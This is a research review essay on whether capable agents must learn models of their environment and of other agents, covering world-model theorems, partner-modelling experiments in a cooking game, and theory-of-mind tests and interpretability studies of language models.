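If every sufficiently capable agent learns a model of the agents around it, designers can train for performance and expect the model to follow, without deciding whether to build one in. Several recent theorems establish something like this for models of the environment. They extend to other agents only under certain conditions, and even then the knowledge they show to be necessary can be much less than a general model of agents.

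### How an agent's choices reveal what it knows

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals in one environment. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. With δ at 0.1, it succeeds at least 90 percent as often as an optimal agent would.

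The theorem shows that such an agent's choices are enough to approximately reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities. The proof does this with a series of bets. Suppose an experimenter wants to know the probability P that a stove lights when the agent turns the knob. The experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. The agent first moves left or right, then turns the knob 50 times. It meets the goal if it moved left and the stove lights at most k times, or if it moved right and the stove lights more than k times.

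The agent can't affect how often the stove lights, so it should commit to the likelier outcome. That is usually "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is close to 50. As the experimenter raises k, the agent switches from right to left near the typical number of successes. If it switches at 25, the estimate of P is 25/50, or one half.

An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. The theorem limits the resulting error:

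|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P̂ is the estimate of P. A goal with fifty attempts has depth 101, because each attempt counts as two sub-goals and the first move counts as one. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. This bound is conservative, because an agent that meets the condition in this example must switch at exactly 25.

Long goals can make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal one, still gives an error of at most 0.071 if the condition holds up to depth 1,001. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, the original agent's error can be as large as 0.015. This is more than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about that event.

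The theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random, that it can get from any state to any other, and that its environment has finitely many states, is fully visible, and has fixed rules. It doesn't depend on how the agent was trained or what is inside it.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent with only immediate goals needs no such model. If the next state determines whether the goal is met, the agent has to know which action gives the best chance of meeting it, but not how good that chance is. For example, if all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were.

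The team tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the reconstructed probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. However, these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment tests only whether the method can recover an existing model. It does not test whether an agent without a built-in model would acquire one.

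### Random choices, average performance and hidden facts

Many trained agents choose partly at random, and few can see everything around them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that choose at random, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin before every bet would succeed at least half as often as an optimal agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. In the stove example, the largest possible error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

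The extension to limited vision still defines goals by the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may know nothing about the rest of the environment. In the extreme case, every state looks the same to the agent and it has nothing to learn.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement that the agent do well on every goal with a limit on its average regret, the fraction of the achievable success rate that it misses. At some point in an episode, the agent bets on whether a particular event will follow a fixed sequence of actions. If its regret averages 3 percent over all its bets, at most 4 percent of them can be on an outcome with a probability of 20 percent or less.

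Such bets show which outcome the agent treats as more likely, but not how likely it is. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities but the same optimal bets. Recovering the probabilities requires varying the odds, for instance by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten different lotteries and an average regret of 1 percent, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the recovered probabilities is at most 0.15. With one lottery at even odds, the bound is 0.5 even for a perfect agent, which is no better than always guessing one half.

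A further theorem concerns memory. If two histories leave an agent with the same memory, it has to bet the same way after both. When the right bets are opposite, it must do badly after at least one of them. The average regret is therefore at least

q × 2γ/(1 + 2γ)

Here q is how often the bet depends on the difference between two such histories and the agent's memory fails to separate them. The two probabilities lie on opposite sides of one half, each at least γ away from it. An agent with lower regret than this must separate more of these histories in its memory.

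All these results depend on what the tasks test. Nayebi points out that no theorem can prove that an agent must distinguish situations its goals never test.

### From the environment to a partner

The three papers prove their theorems for a single agent in an environment, so applying them to other agents is an inference from the theorems and not something the papers show. The simplest case is a partner whose policy ρ never changes and depends only on the current state. From the ego agent's point of view, such a partner is part of the environment:

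P(s′ | s, a) = Σ ρ(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

T gives the probability of the next state s′ when the ego agent makes move a and the partner makes move b. The sum is over the partner's possible moves. An ego agent that meets the conditions of Richens and colleagues has an approximate model of P, which combines how the kitchen works with how the partner behaves.

The ego agent doesn't have to know how much the partner and the environment each contribute to an outcome. Suppose a pot gains an onion on 45 percent of the partner's trips. The partner might bring an onion on 90 percent of trips to a pot whose lid jams on 50 percent of attempts, or on 50 percent of trips to a pot whose lid jams on 10 percent of attempts. The ego agent can be optimal for every goal in this kitchen without knowing which is true. But if someone repairs the lid, the pot will gain an onion on 90 percent of trips in the first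 case and 50 percent in the second.

Sometimes the next state shows what the partner did. In Overcooked, for example, both cooks are visible, so a good model of P includes predictions of the partner's movements. But these predictions cover only the states of that kitchen, and they don't explain the movements in terms that would transfer to another kitchen.

An agent needs to know more to adapt to changes in its environment than to pursue new goals. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, in which the agent must adapt to many changes in how its environment works. That agent must learn how the parts of the environment affect each other, which an agent pursuing new goals in a fixed environment may never need to know. The same seems to hold for partners. A cook that must still perform well after the lid is repaired has to learn which effects come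 from the partner's habits and which come from the pot.

Real partners may also fail to satisfy the theorem's conditions:

- A partner with memory doesn't respond to the current state alone, so its memory becomes a hidden part of the environment.
- A partner that is still learning changes the transition probabilities over time.
- In Forced Coordination, a partner that never passes an onion makes some states impossible to reach.

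The theorem can't settle the choice between designs either, because it applies to any agent. A library of specialists that could meet the same goals would also contain a model of its environment in the theorem's sense, even if no part of it predicted anything.

### When partners vary

The ego agent needs to know something about its particular partner only when partners vary, and in that case it can't observe the partner's type. When the type stays fixed, Cifuentes's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires every state to be reachable from every other, and the agent can't move from a state with one partner to a state with another. Nayebi's memory theorem covers this case because it doesn't have that requirement.

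The pot-filler and server from earlier head for the onions on 90 and 30 percent of their trips. Suppose the ego agent meets each equally often and has to bet on the partner's next trip, in a kitchen that looks the same with both. If its memory doesn't separate the two partners, its best strategy is always to bet on the onions. This is optimal with the pot-filler, but with the server the agent is right 30 percent of the time when 70 percent was possible, a regret of 57 percent. The average regret across the two partners is about 29 percent, which equals the bound when q is 1 and γ is 0.2.

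If only one bet in ten were about the partner's next trip, the unavoidable regret would be about 3 percent. An agent with an average regret of 5 percent could then ignore the difference between partners.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary rewards. If two partners call for different actions and the agent's memory is the same with both, then with at least one of them the agent must get less reward than it could. When the best action is the same, as with the clockwise and anticlockwise cooks, the agent loses no reward by failing to tell them apart. This argument complements value equivalence, which showed which details a planner can leave out, by identifying some that an agent has to keep.

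| Training situation | What good performance requires the agent to represent |
|---|---|
| One fixed partner and many long goals | The combined behaviour of kitchen and partner |
| Varied partners that all call for the same action | Nothing about which partner is present |
| Varied partners that call for different actions and look different at a glance | A response to the current view |
| Varied partners that call for different actions and look alike at a glance | A memory that separates partners needing different actions |
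| Varied partners whose different traits matter in different tasks | Each trait, as far as the tasks depend on it |

Even in the fourth case, the agent needs to remember only "serve" or "fill pots", and a library's selector could supply that as well as a general agent model could. Training pushes an agent towards a reusable description of its partner only when the same facts about the partner matter in several ways. For example, an agent that cooks with a partner and later moves furniture with it would benefit from remembering that the partner is slow but strong.

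This kind of argument may not extend to some knowledge about a partner. Nayebi shows that an agent can know what tends to follow each action without knowing what would have followed a different action on the same occasion. Suppose a partner steps aside half the time, whichever way the ego agent moves. After a collision on the left, the ego agent can't tell from these probabilities whether the partner would have stepped aside if the ego agent had gone right. It doesn't need the answer to choose its next move, though assigning blame for the collision may depend on it.

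### A network that can direct its partner

Mon-Williams and colleagues set up a kitchen game in which the best action depends on the partner. The partner can either prepare ingredients or serve soup, and may be much faster at one job than the other. Besides the usual moves, the ego agent has an action that assigns the partner one of the two jobs. To use it well, the agent has to find out which job the partner does faster, which a single frame of the game doesn't show.

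The ego agent's recurrent network has 128 memory units. It was trained only on the reward for finished soups and, early in training, a bonus for intermediate steps. A partner's speed at each job is the number of time steps it has to wait between actions. The researchers drew these waits from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 steps for training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 for testing. Because 2 and 3 are in both lists, 4 of the 25 possible test combinations could also have come up in training. The other 21 included at least one wait that was not used in training.

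In five small kitchens, the team compared this network with one that had no memory and another that had a memory but had trained with only one partner. The network trained with varied partners earned the most reward overall. The time its partners spent on each job also matched their relative speeds more closely.

These results come from the best of five training runs for each network in each kitchen. They show what training on reward can produce, but not how reliably it does so.

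To see what the networks stored in memory, the team recorded their memory states over 20 episodes with each of 46 partners in each kitchen. They then trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each job from those states. At the start of an episode, these probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the episode went on and was highest for the network trained with varied partners.

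The team trained the probes on 16 of the 20 episodes with each partner and tested them on the other 4. This made the test fairly easy, because every test partner was also in the training data. The results show that the memory state differs consistently between the speeds in that data, but not that a probe could identify the speed of a new partner.

### Variety is not enough

A third comparison network trained with the full range of partners but couldn't direct them. Partner speeds were much harder to decode from its memory, even harder than from that of the network trained with a single partner. A network therefore learns to keep track of varied partners only if their differences affect what it should do.

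This fits the theory, but the comparison is imperfect because a cook that can't give orders may still benefit from knowing its partner's speed. It could do more of the work that a slow partner leaves undone. Being able to direct the partner probably makes this knowledge more valuable, but the knowledge would have some value without it.

Part of the difference in decodability may also come from how much each network saw of its partner and when. One network could assign both jobs and observe the results at any time. For the other, the team switched the partner's job halfway so that the network could observe both.

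The ego agent's speed also mattered. In the main experiments, it had to wait 2 steps between actions. A faster ego agent tended to learn a policy that ignored its partner, presumably because it could do most of the work alone. A slower one had trouble learning to cook at all. Modelling the same set of partners can therefore help one ego agent and not another.

### A switched partner and a cook without sight

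In another experiment, the partner could change during the episode. Half of the training episodes switched partners at a random moment in the middle part of the game. In the test, the network played 300 steps with a partner that prepared ingredients quickly but served slowly, then 300 steps with one that had the opposite strengths.

Soup production fell when the partner changed and then recovered in all three kitchens tested. The network assigned the first partner mostly to ingredients and the second mostly to serving. Its memory states also became more like those in ordinary episodes with partners like the second one.

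The new partner always had the opposite strengths, so the network might have needed only a simple rule to give the partner the other job if production drops. Switching to a partner that was slow at both jobs, or one that had the same strengths but was slower, would better test whether the network estimates the partner's speed at each job.

In the last experiment, the ego agent couldn't see anything beyond its own square, including its partner. It knew its position, the direction it was facing and what it was holding. The partner prepared ingredients, and its skill depended on how often it acted at random. The team tested six new levels of randomness, from 0 to 100 percent.

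| Agent without sight | Soups per episode |
|---|---|
| Memory, trained with varied partners | 9.43 |
| Memory, trained with one partner | 5.8 |
| No memory | 1.08 |

Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that these agents also develop internal models of their partners. They support this with the number of soups and report no probes of the agents' memories. Most of the gap between the first and last rows could come from remembering the kitchen, because an agent that sees only its own square and has no memory can't know whether it has just found the pot empty.

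The gap between the first two rows is more informative because both agents have memory. Training with varied partners raised production by about 63 percent, but the agent could have learned a flexible routine, such as checking the pot and fetching an onion if the pot isn't ready. With that routine, it would do more of the work beside a poor partner without estimating how poor the partner is.

### Information that is present and information that is used

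A probe shows that a network's memory contains information about the partner, but not that the network uses this information to choose its actions. For example, a network paired with the clockwise and anticlockwise cooks might retain where it last saw its partner. A probe could then tell the two cooks apart, even though the difference never affects the network's actions.

The probes could decode some information about speed from the memory of the network trained with a single partner, even though that network had no reason to learn about differences between partners. As with the CECP cooperator's memory, the probes may have detected only how much soup was cooking. The most informative figure is therefore how much more accurate the probes were with the network trained on varied partners.

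Even that extra information might be only a record of the orders the network gave its partner, not an estimate of the partner's speed. The network trained with varied partners usually gives its partner the job the partner is faster at, so a probe could use the order "serve" to predict that the partner is probably quick at serving. Comparing partners that get the same orders but differ in speed would show whether the network's memory contains more than the orders.

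The theorems don't remove this ambiguity, because they only set a minimum. Nayebi proves that two agents with almost perfect scores on the same tests draw the same distinctions, but only if neither draws unnecessary ones. Trained networks often do. Mikulik and colleagues, for example, found networks that remembered more than the optimal agent needed. A linear probe can also miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, so low probe accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent.

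The orders are good evidence that the network uses some information about its partner. Its assignments followed the partner's strengths more closely than those of a network without memory, and they changed after the switch. It is still uncertain whether the information that the probes detect is what guides those assignments.

A causal test would swap the network's memory states between two episodes in which the kitchen looks the same but the partners have opposite strengths, then check whether the network gives each partner the wrong job. Because a memory state also includes other information, such as the last order, a narrower test would change only the part that the probe uses to read speed. If the network relies on that part to assign jobs, changing it should affect the assignments more than a random change of the same size.

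Rabinowitz and colleagues did something similar with the ToMnet. They swapped the embeddings of different agents, and its predictions became much worse. But they had designed the ToMnet so that information from past episodes could reach the predictions only through the embedding. A recurrent policy has no such channel, so researchers first have to find the relevant part of its memory.

Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest another kind of transplant for future work. They would start a new episode with the network's memory from an earlier episode with the same partner, and check whether the network adapts faster than it does with a blank memory. If it did, the memory would contain information about the partner that is useful beyond a single episode.

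The experiments so far cover one game, in kitchens no larger than five by five squares, and a partner's type consists of two speeds or a level of randomness. Psychologists may expect more from a model of another person. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, report a workshop talk in which Geoff Bird of the University of Oxford argued that the core of theory of mind is generalizing a person's traits across contexts. Researchers could test for this by transplanting the memory into a different kitchen, or into a task where the partner's slowness with ingredients would show up as slowness at something else. The reward in these experiments never required the network to remember a partner long enough to use the memory in a new kitchen or task.

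## Theory of mind in language models: a reusable model or learned shortcuts

Language models learn to predict the next word in text by very many authors. These authors and the people they write about differ in what they know and want, so a network that kept track of those differences would predict the text better. Language models are the largest case of one network that covers many agents, since they use the same weights for every author and character. Those weights could encode a general model of agents, but they could instead encode thousands of narrow shortcuts, such as always answering that a character will look for an object where she left it.

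A general model of other agents should keep working when the story changes, and a language model that has one should be able to use the predictions when choosing its own moves. By contrast, learned shortcuts should work only in situations that resemble the training text.

### False-belief stories and small changes to them

The first evidence came from written versions of the Sally-Anne test, the false-belief task that Rabinowitz and colleagues rebuilt as a maze. The psychologist Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3.5 answered 93 percent of such questions correctly, about the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). For his evaluation published in 2024, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories by hand so that models couldn't have memorized them. GPT-4 did about as well on these as six-year-olds,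 according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The newer model was matched to younger children, which shows how much these comparisons depend on the stories and the scoring.

Strachan and colleagues (2024) tested people and models on a wider set of tasks that also covered irony, indirect requests and social blunders. GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs and better on irony.

Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to standard false-belief tests could make GPT-3.5 fail, even though it passed many of the originals. In one original story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the character expected chocolate.

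Newer models do much better, though not on every kind of change. Because recent models may have trained on Ullman's examples, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote 14 new questions for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), two for each of seven kinds of change. They mostly tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The table shows average scores from 0 to 1, with half marks for answers that were nearly right or that the model corrected when asked to explain them.

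| Model | Five other kinds of change | Transparent container | Object on top of something, in plain view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

In one of the stories that every model failed, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower to the top of a suitcase. Adu would see it there as soon as he came back. In its written reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

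De Haan and colleagues think these two changes are hard because the reader has to picture the scene. They also think the models could already solve most of the altered stories, and that reasoning makes them apply this ability more reliably. But Claude's reasoning also fits a habit triggered by the story's structure. Adding a sentence that says Adu sees the top of the suitcase when he walks in would help distinguish the two explanations. A model that couldn't picture the room should then answer correctly, while one that was following the habit might still choose the chest.

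A larger set of results, which de Haan and colleagues took from earlier work, more strongly supports the idea that models habitually answer with the object's old place. In the false-belief version of the stories, the character misses the move and should expect the object in its old place, while in the true-belief version the character sees the move and should expect it in the new one. A model that always answered with the old place would therefore score 100 percent on the false-belief version and 0 percent on the true-belief version.

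OpenAI's o3-mini came closer to this pattern when it reasoned for longer. At its low reasoning setting, it answered 62.5 percent of the false-belief questions and 65.5 percent of the true-belief questions correctly. At its high setting, it scored 99.5 and 28.5 percent, so its average stayed at 64 percent. A high score on false-belief stories alone can therefore be misleading. With more reasoning, the larger o1's true-belief score rose from 37 to 49 percent, while its false-belief score hardly changed.

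Low scores on theory-of-mind tests can also mislead. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) describes a system that turns a story into a formal record of events, has a program check the record, and gives the record to the language model along with the question. This raised scores substantially on several harder tests. Much of the difficulty in those tests may therefore come from following a long story, which a model could fail to do even if it reasoned well about beliefs.

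### A word game that no single habit can win

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) avoids familiar stories by having two copies of a language model play a coordination game. Each player has a profession, and both see the same four words. They score if they choose the same word without communicating. In an invented example, a chef and a surgeon choose from "oven", "scalpel", "knife" and "time".

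The best choice depends on what each player knows, and the instructions tell both players who knows what. If both know the other's profession, they should choose "knife", which relates to both professions. If the chef knows that the other player is a surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the chef, they should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of kitchens. If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "time", a common word that favours neither.

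A habit such as choosing the shared word works in only one of these three conditions. Fourteen models each played 90 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two conditions. In the third, it had trouble unless it was instructed to think about what the other player knew.

Most of the other models, which were much smaller, found the expected word in only about 20 to 30 percent of games in the second condition. Two players choosing at random would both choose it 6 percent of the time. The usual mistake was that the player who knew both professions chose its own word or the shared one, as if the other player had the same information.

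The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are the best behavioural evidence here for something more flexible than a set of habits, but the test favoured it in two ways. The same model wrote the scenarios, so its associations between words and professions shaped the right answers. It also played with a copy of itself. The Overcooked and Hanabi experiments showed that success in self-play doesn't guarantee success with a stranger. Pairing it with models from other companies, or with people, would be a stricter test.

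### Predicting a partner and responding to it

In the word game, a model has to act on what it works out about the other player, whereas most earlier tests only asked questions about a character. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that relying on such questions is a serious flaw. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it. People who can predict someone usually act on the prediction, so psychologists can often test one ability and assume the other, but that assumption may be wrong for language models.

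They measure the first ability by the share of correct predictions, and the second by regret, the reward that a player misses by not playing the best response:

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r*ₜ is the reward that the best response would earn in round t, and rₜ is what the player earned.

In the simplest experiment, a language model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best response wins every round, so random play scores an average of 1 point less per round. The model chose its own move and predicted the opponent's in response to separate prompts.

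The comparison system was a simple reinforcement learner with no earlier training. It kept a table of how well each move had done after each possible previous round, and gave every untried move a high starting score, so it soon tried them all. It made its predictions from a similar table of counts.

| System | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
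|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek R1, 32B distilled version | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played about as badly as a random player. The distilled DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, played as well as the simple learner but predicted much worse. Like the specialists in earlier sections, it could respond well without making an explicit prediction. Asking a model what another agent will do can therefore make the model seem better or worse at adapting than it is.

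Better predictions weren't enough to make the older models play well. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B the opponent's actual next move, its regret was still 0.24 per round, about three times that of the simple learner. Telling the model to maximize its reward reduced this to 0.15. Removing the payoff table from the prompt as well reduced it to 0.10, so part of the regret seems to have come from difficulty making sense of a long prompt.

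The reasoning model was also unreliable when Riemer and colleagues tested it with partners that played tit-for-tat, basing each move on the model's move in the previous round. In the coordination game Battle of the Sexes, its regret was 0.05 per round, compared with 0.47 for the simple learner. But in the prisoner's dilemma, its regret was 4.79, compared with 0.25, even though it correctly predicted 89 percent of its partner's moves. Predicting the current move isn't enough against tit-for-tat, because a player also has to consider how its own choice will affect the partner's next move.

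A similar gap appears in tests with stories. According to *DialToM* (2026), models tested on SimpleToM (Gu et al., 2024) could identify what a character knew but often failed to use this to predict the character's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the wider pattern as a gap between knowing and doing.

### Knowing and doing in the same household

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities on the same tasks with more recent models. Two or more agents move things around a simulated house. Each agent is barred from some rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, but only its partner can reach that cabinet. At the end, each agent answers a question about what another agent knows, such as what state that agent thinks the fridge is in. The table shows percentages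 averaged over three attempts at each task.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief questions correct | Hard tasks completed | Belief questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

The team emphasizes the hard tasks, where none of the seven models tested completed any task in all three attempts. But some of the gap between completing tasks and answering belief questions comes from how the team produced the hard tasks. An AI system wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and for the hard set, 90 percent of the examples were tasks that current models had failed to complete. The team chose examples by whether the models had acted correctly, not by whether they had answered the belief questions. For the standard set, 80 percent of the examples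 were failed tasks, and both Gemini models did better at completing the standard tasks than at answering the questions.

A model also has more chances to go wrong in a task than on a single question. If a task required ten correct decisions and a model got each one right 80 percent of the time, it would complete the task 11 percent of the time. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of its knowledge a model fails to use.

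The recordings of failed attempts are better evidence. The team examined 40 and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, an agent knew the right cabinet but told its partners only after they had used up their messages and put the object in the wrong place. The team had thrown out any task that agents couldn't complete when they all had full information, so the failures didn't come from a lack of basic household skills. The models couldn't reliably use what they knew about a partner to decide what to tell it and when.

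### Opponents that adapt

Recent models look better in two classic games. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) began with the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by predicting the employer. Models and people played the employee for 150 rounds against a computer program that adjusted its choices to what the employee seemed to expect.

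Some models played a second version in which they first predicted the employer's choice, and that prediction then determined the best reply. This directly addresses the problem Riemer and colleagues found, because the model can't make a prediction and then ignore it.

| Model | Average payoff, ordinary instructions | Average payoff, prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
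| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 when it predicted first, earned about as much as people did. All the others earned significantly less.

But accurate prediction can't explain all of the improvement. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both models earned much more when they predicted first. Across the groups, players that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more. Predicting first may have helped mainly by making the models less repetitive, and so harder for the program to exploit.

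Sohail and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek in rock-paper-scissors, with 40 rounds against each of three opponents. They replaced the names of the moves with meaningless letters because models have biases about the usual names. The opponents differed in how many steps ahead they reasoned. The simplest didn't model the player's beliefs, and the most sophisticated took into account what the player expected of it. GPT-5 adjusted its own depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than the human participants.

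That is very different from Llama 2's random play against an opponent that never changed its move. But the people had at most three seconds for each choice, while GPT-5 could reason at length and see the earlier rounds. The team also inferred the depth of reasoning by fitting mathematical models of learning to the players' choices, and quite different internal processes could produce the same pattern of play.

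### What pre-training pays for

The rock-paper-scissors experiments also show why pre-training has to be counted separately from adaptation. In the notation used earlier, C₀ is the learning a general model needs before it meets any agent, and c is the further learning it needs for each new one. C₀ is enormous for a language model and zero for the simple learner. Over 100 rounds against an opponent that repeated one move, the simple learner gave up only about 8 points, compared with 97 for Llama 2 and about 7 for the distilled DeepSeek R1.

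In this game, pre-training gave almost no advantage. The better of these two language models did only about as well as the learner, so no number of such opponents would justify the pre-training, though the model has many other uses. A language model also needs far more computation per move than a table of values.

The word game, by contrast, lasts for only one choice, so the simple learner had no earlier rounds to learn from and could only guess. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated immediately because it had learned in pre-training what chefs and surgeons tend to think of, and it could read a description of what each player knew. Pre-training is most useful when general knowledge about people can replace experience with a particular partner, and less useful when the partner's behaviour is arbitrary and there are many rounds to learn from, as with an opponent that always plays rock.

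### How a model looks up who believes what

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model uses the same process for different characters. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) looked for such a process inside Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes a container holds, the model should answer "coffee" for the cup and, if she couldn't see Bob, "unknown" for the bottle.

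A language model of this kind processes text in a series of layers. In each layer it holds a list of numbers for every word (more precisely, for every token, which may be part of a word), and a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier words to later ones. The team found that Llama answers these questions in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second. These marks are present at the characters and containers in layers 20 to 34.
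2. It copies the marks for the character and the container to the drink they belong with. By layers 33 to 38, the position of "coffee" holds the marks for the second character and second container, along with a mark for the second drink.
3. It copies the marks for the character and container in the question to the end of the text. Attention then finds the drink with matching marks and retrieves its order mark, "second drink", but not yet the word itself.
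4. Between layers 52 and 56, it uses that mark to fetch the word "coffee".

The team calls each of these retrievals a lookback. It works much like looking up a book's shelf number in a catalogue, then using that number to find the book.

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on pairs of stories and copied part of its internal state from one run into the other. Suppose that in the second story Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with water. The question is still what Carla believes the cup contains, so the answer is now tea. When they copied the state after layer 56 at the end of the text from the second run into the first, the answer to the first story changed from coffee to tea, because by then the state contained the word "tea".

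Copying the same state from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to beer, which isn't the right answer to either question and doesn't appear in the second story. The result makes sense if the copied state represented "the first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story. This is much stronger evidence than a probe can provide, because it shows that the model uses the information to produce its answer.

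Other stories state whether one character can see the other. If Carla can see Bob's actions, she knows what is in the bottle. The model creates another mark at the sentence that says whether she can see him, and later uses it to retrieve what he did. In layers 10 to 23, copying the model's state at that sentence from a story where Carla can see Bob was enough to change the answer from "unknown" to the drink. After layer 31, copying the state at the question and answer had the same effect. In the layers between, changing the answer required copying both, which suggests that the model was matching one mark with another.

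### Whether the same circuit serves other characters and stories

Within these stories, the mechanism is clearly reusable. The marks record order rather than identity, so the same operation works for Bob, Carla or anyone else, and the effects were consistent across 80 stories with different details. This resembles the general agent model described earlier, with its shared weights and short record of each agent. Separate habits for particular names or drinks would not produce the answer "beer" when the researchers moved a mark for the first drink.

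The evidence is weaker for other kinds of story. The main experiments used stories with two characters, two containers and nearly the same plot, and included only those the model had answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, a separate collection of stories. They also analysed two other models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 14B. In their own stories, a character who misses an action usually has no belief about the result. The Sally-Anne test is harder in this respect because Sally has a belief that is out of date.

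The mechanism may also be a general system for linking items in a text, rather than one specific to reasoning about minds. Such a system could handle "Carla, cup, coffee" in the same way as "box, red, heavy". Earlier studies found that language models use similar marks to track which property belongs to which object. A formal record of events also raises scores on theory-of-mind tests, and both findings suggest that much of the task is keeping track of what the text says.

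A model could also have a reusable way of looking up beliefs and still fail on altered stories because nothing in the text made it update what Adu knows. Prakash and colleagues included a sentence in their stories that states explicitly who can see what, while the reader has to infer this in the story of the flower on the suitcase. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and doing so would require access to a model's internal states. Researchers could copy the internal state for "Adu can see the suitcase" into the altered story and check whether the answer changes.

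Even then, the experiment would cover only what a character knows at one moment. An ego agent in a kitchen also needs to know what its partner is like, such as whether it is slow, careless or fond of tomatoes. The characters in these stories have no such traits, so the experiments don't test generalization across contexts, which Geoff Bird emphasized in the talk reported by Alon and colleagues. Researchers could adapt the copying method to test this by describing a character as careless in one story, copying the internal state for that character into a story about a different task, and checking whether the model predicts more mistakes from the character there.
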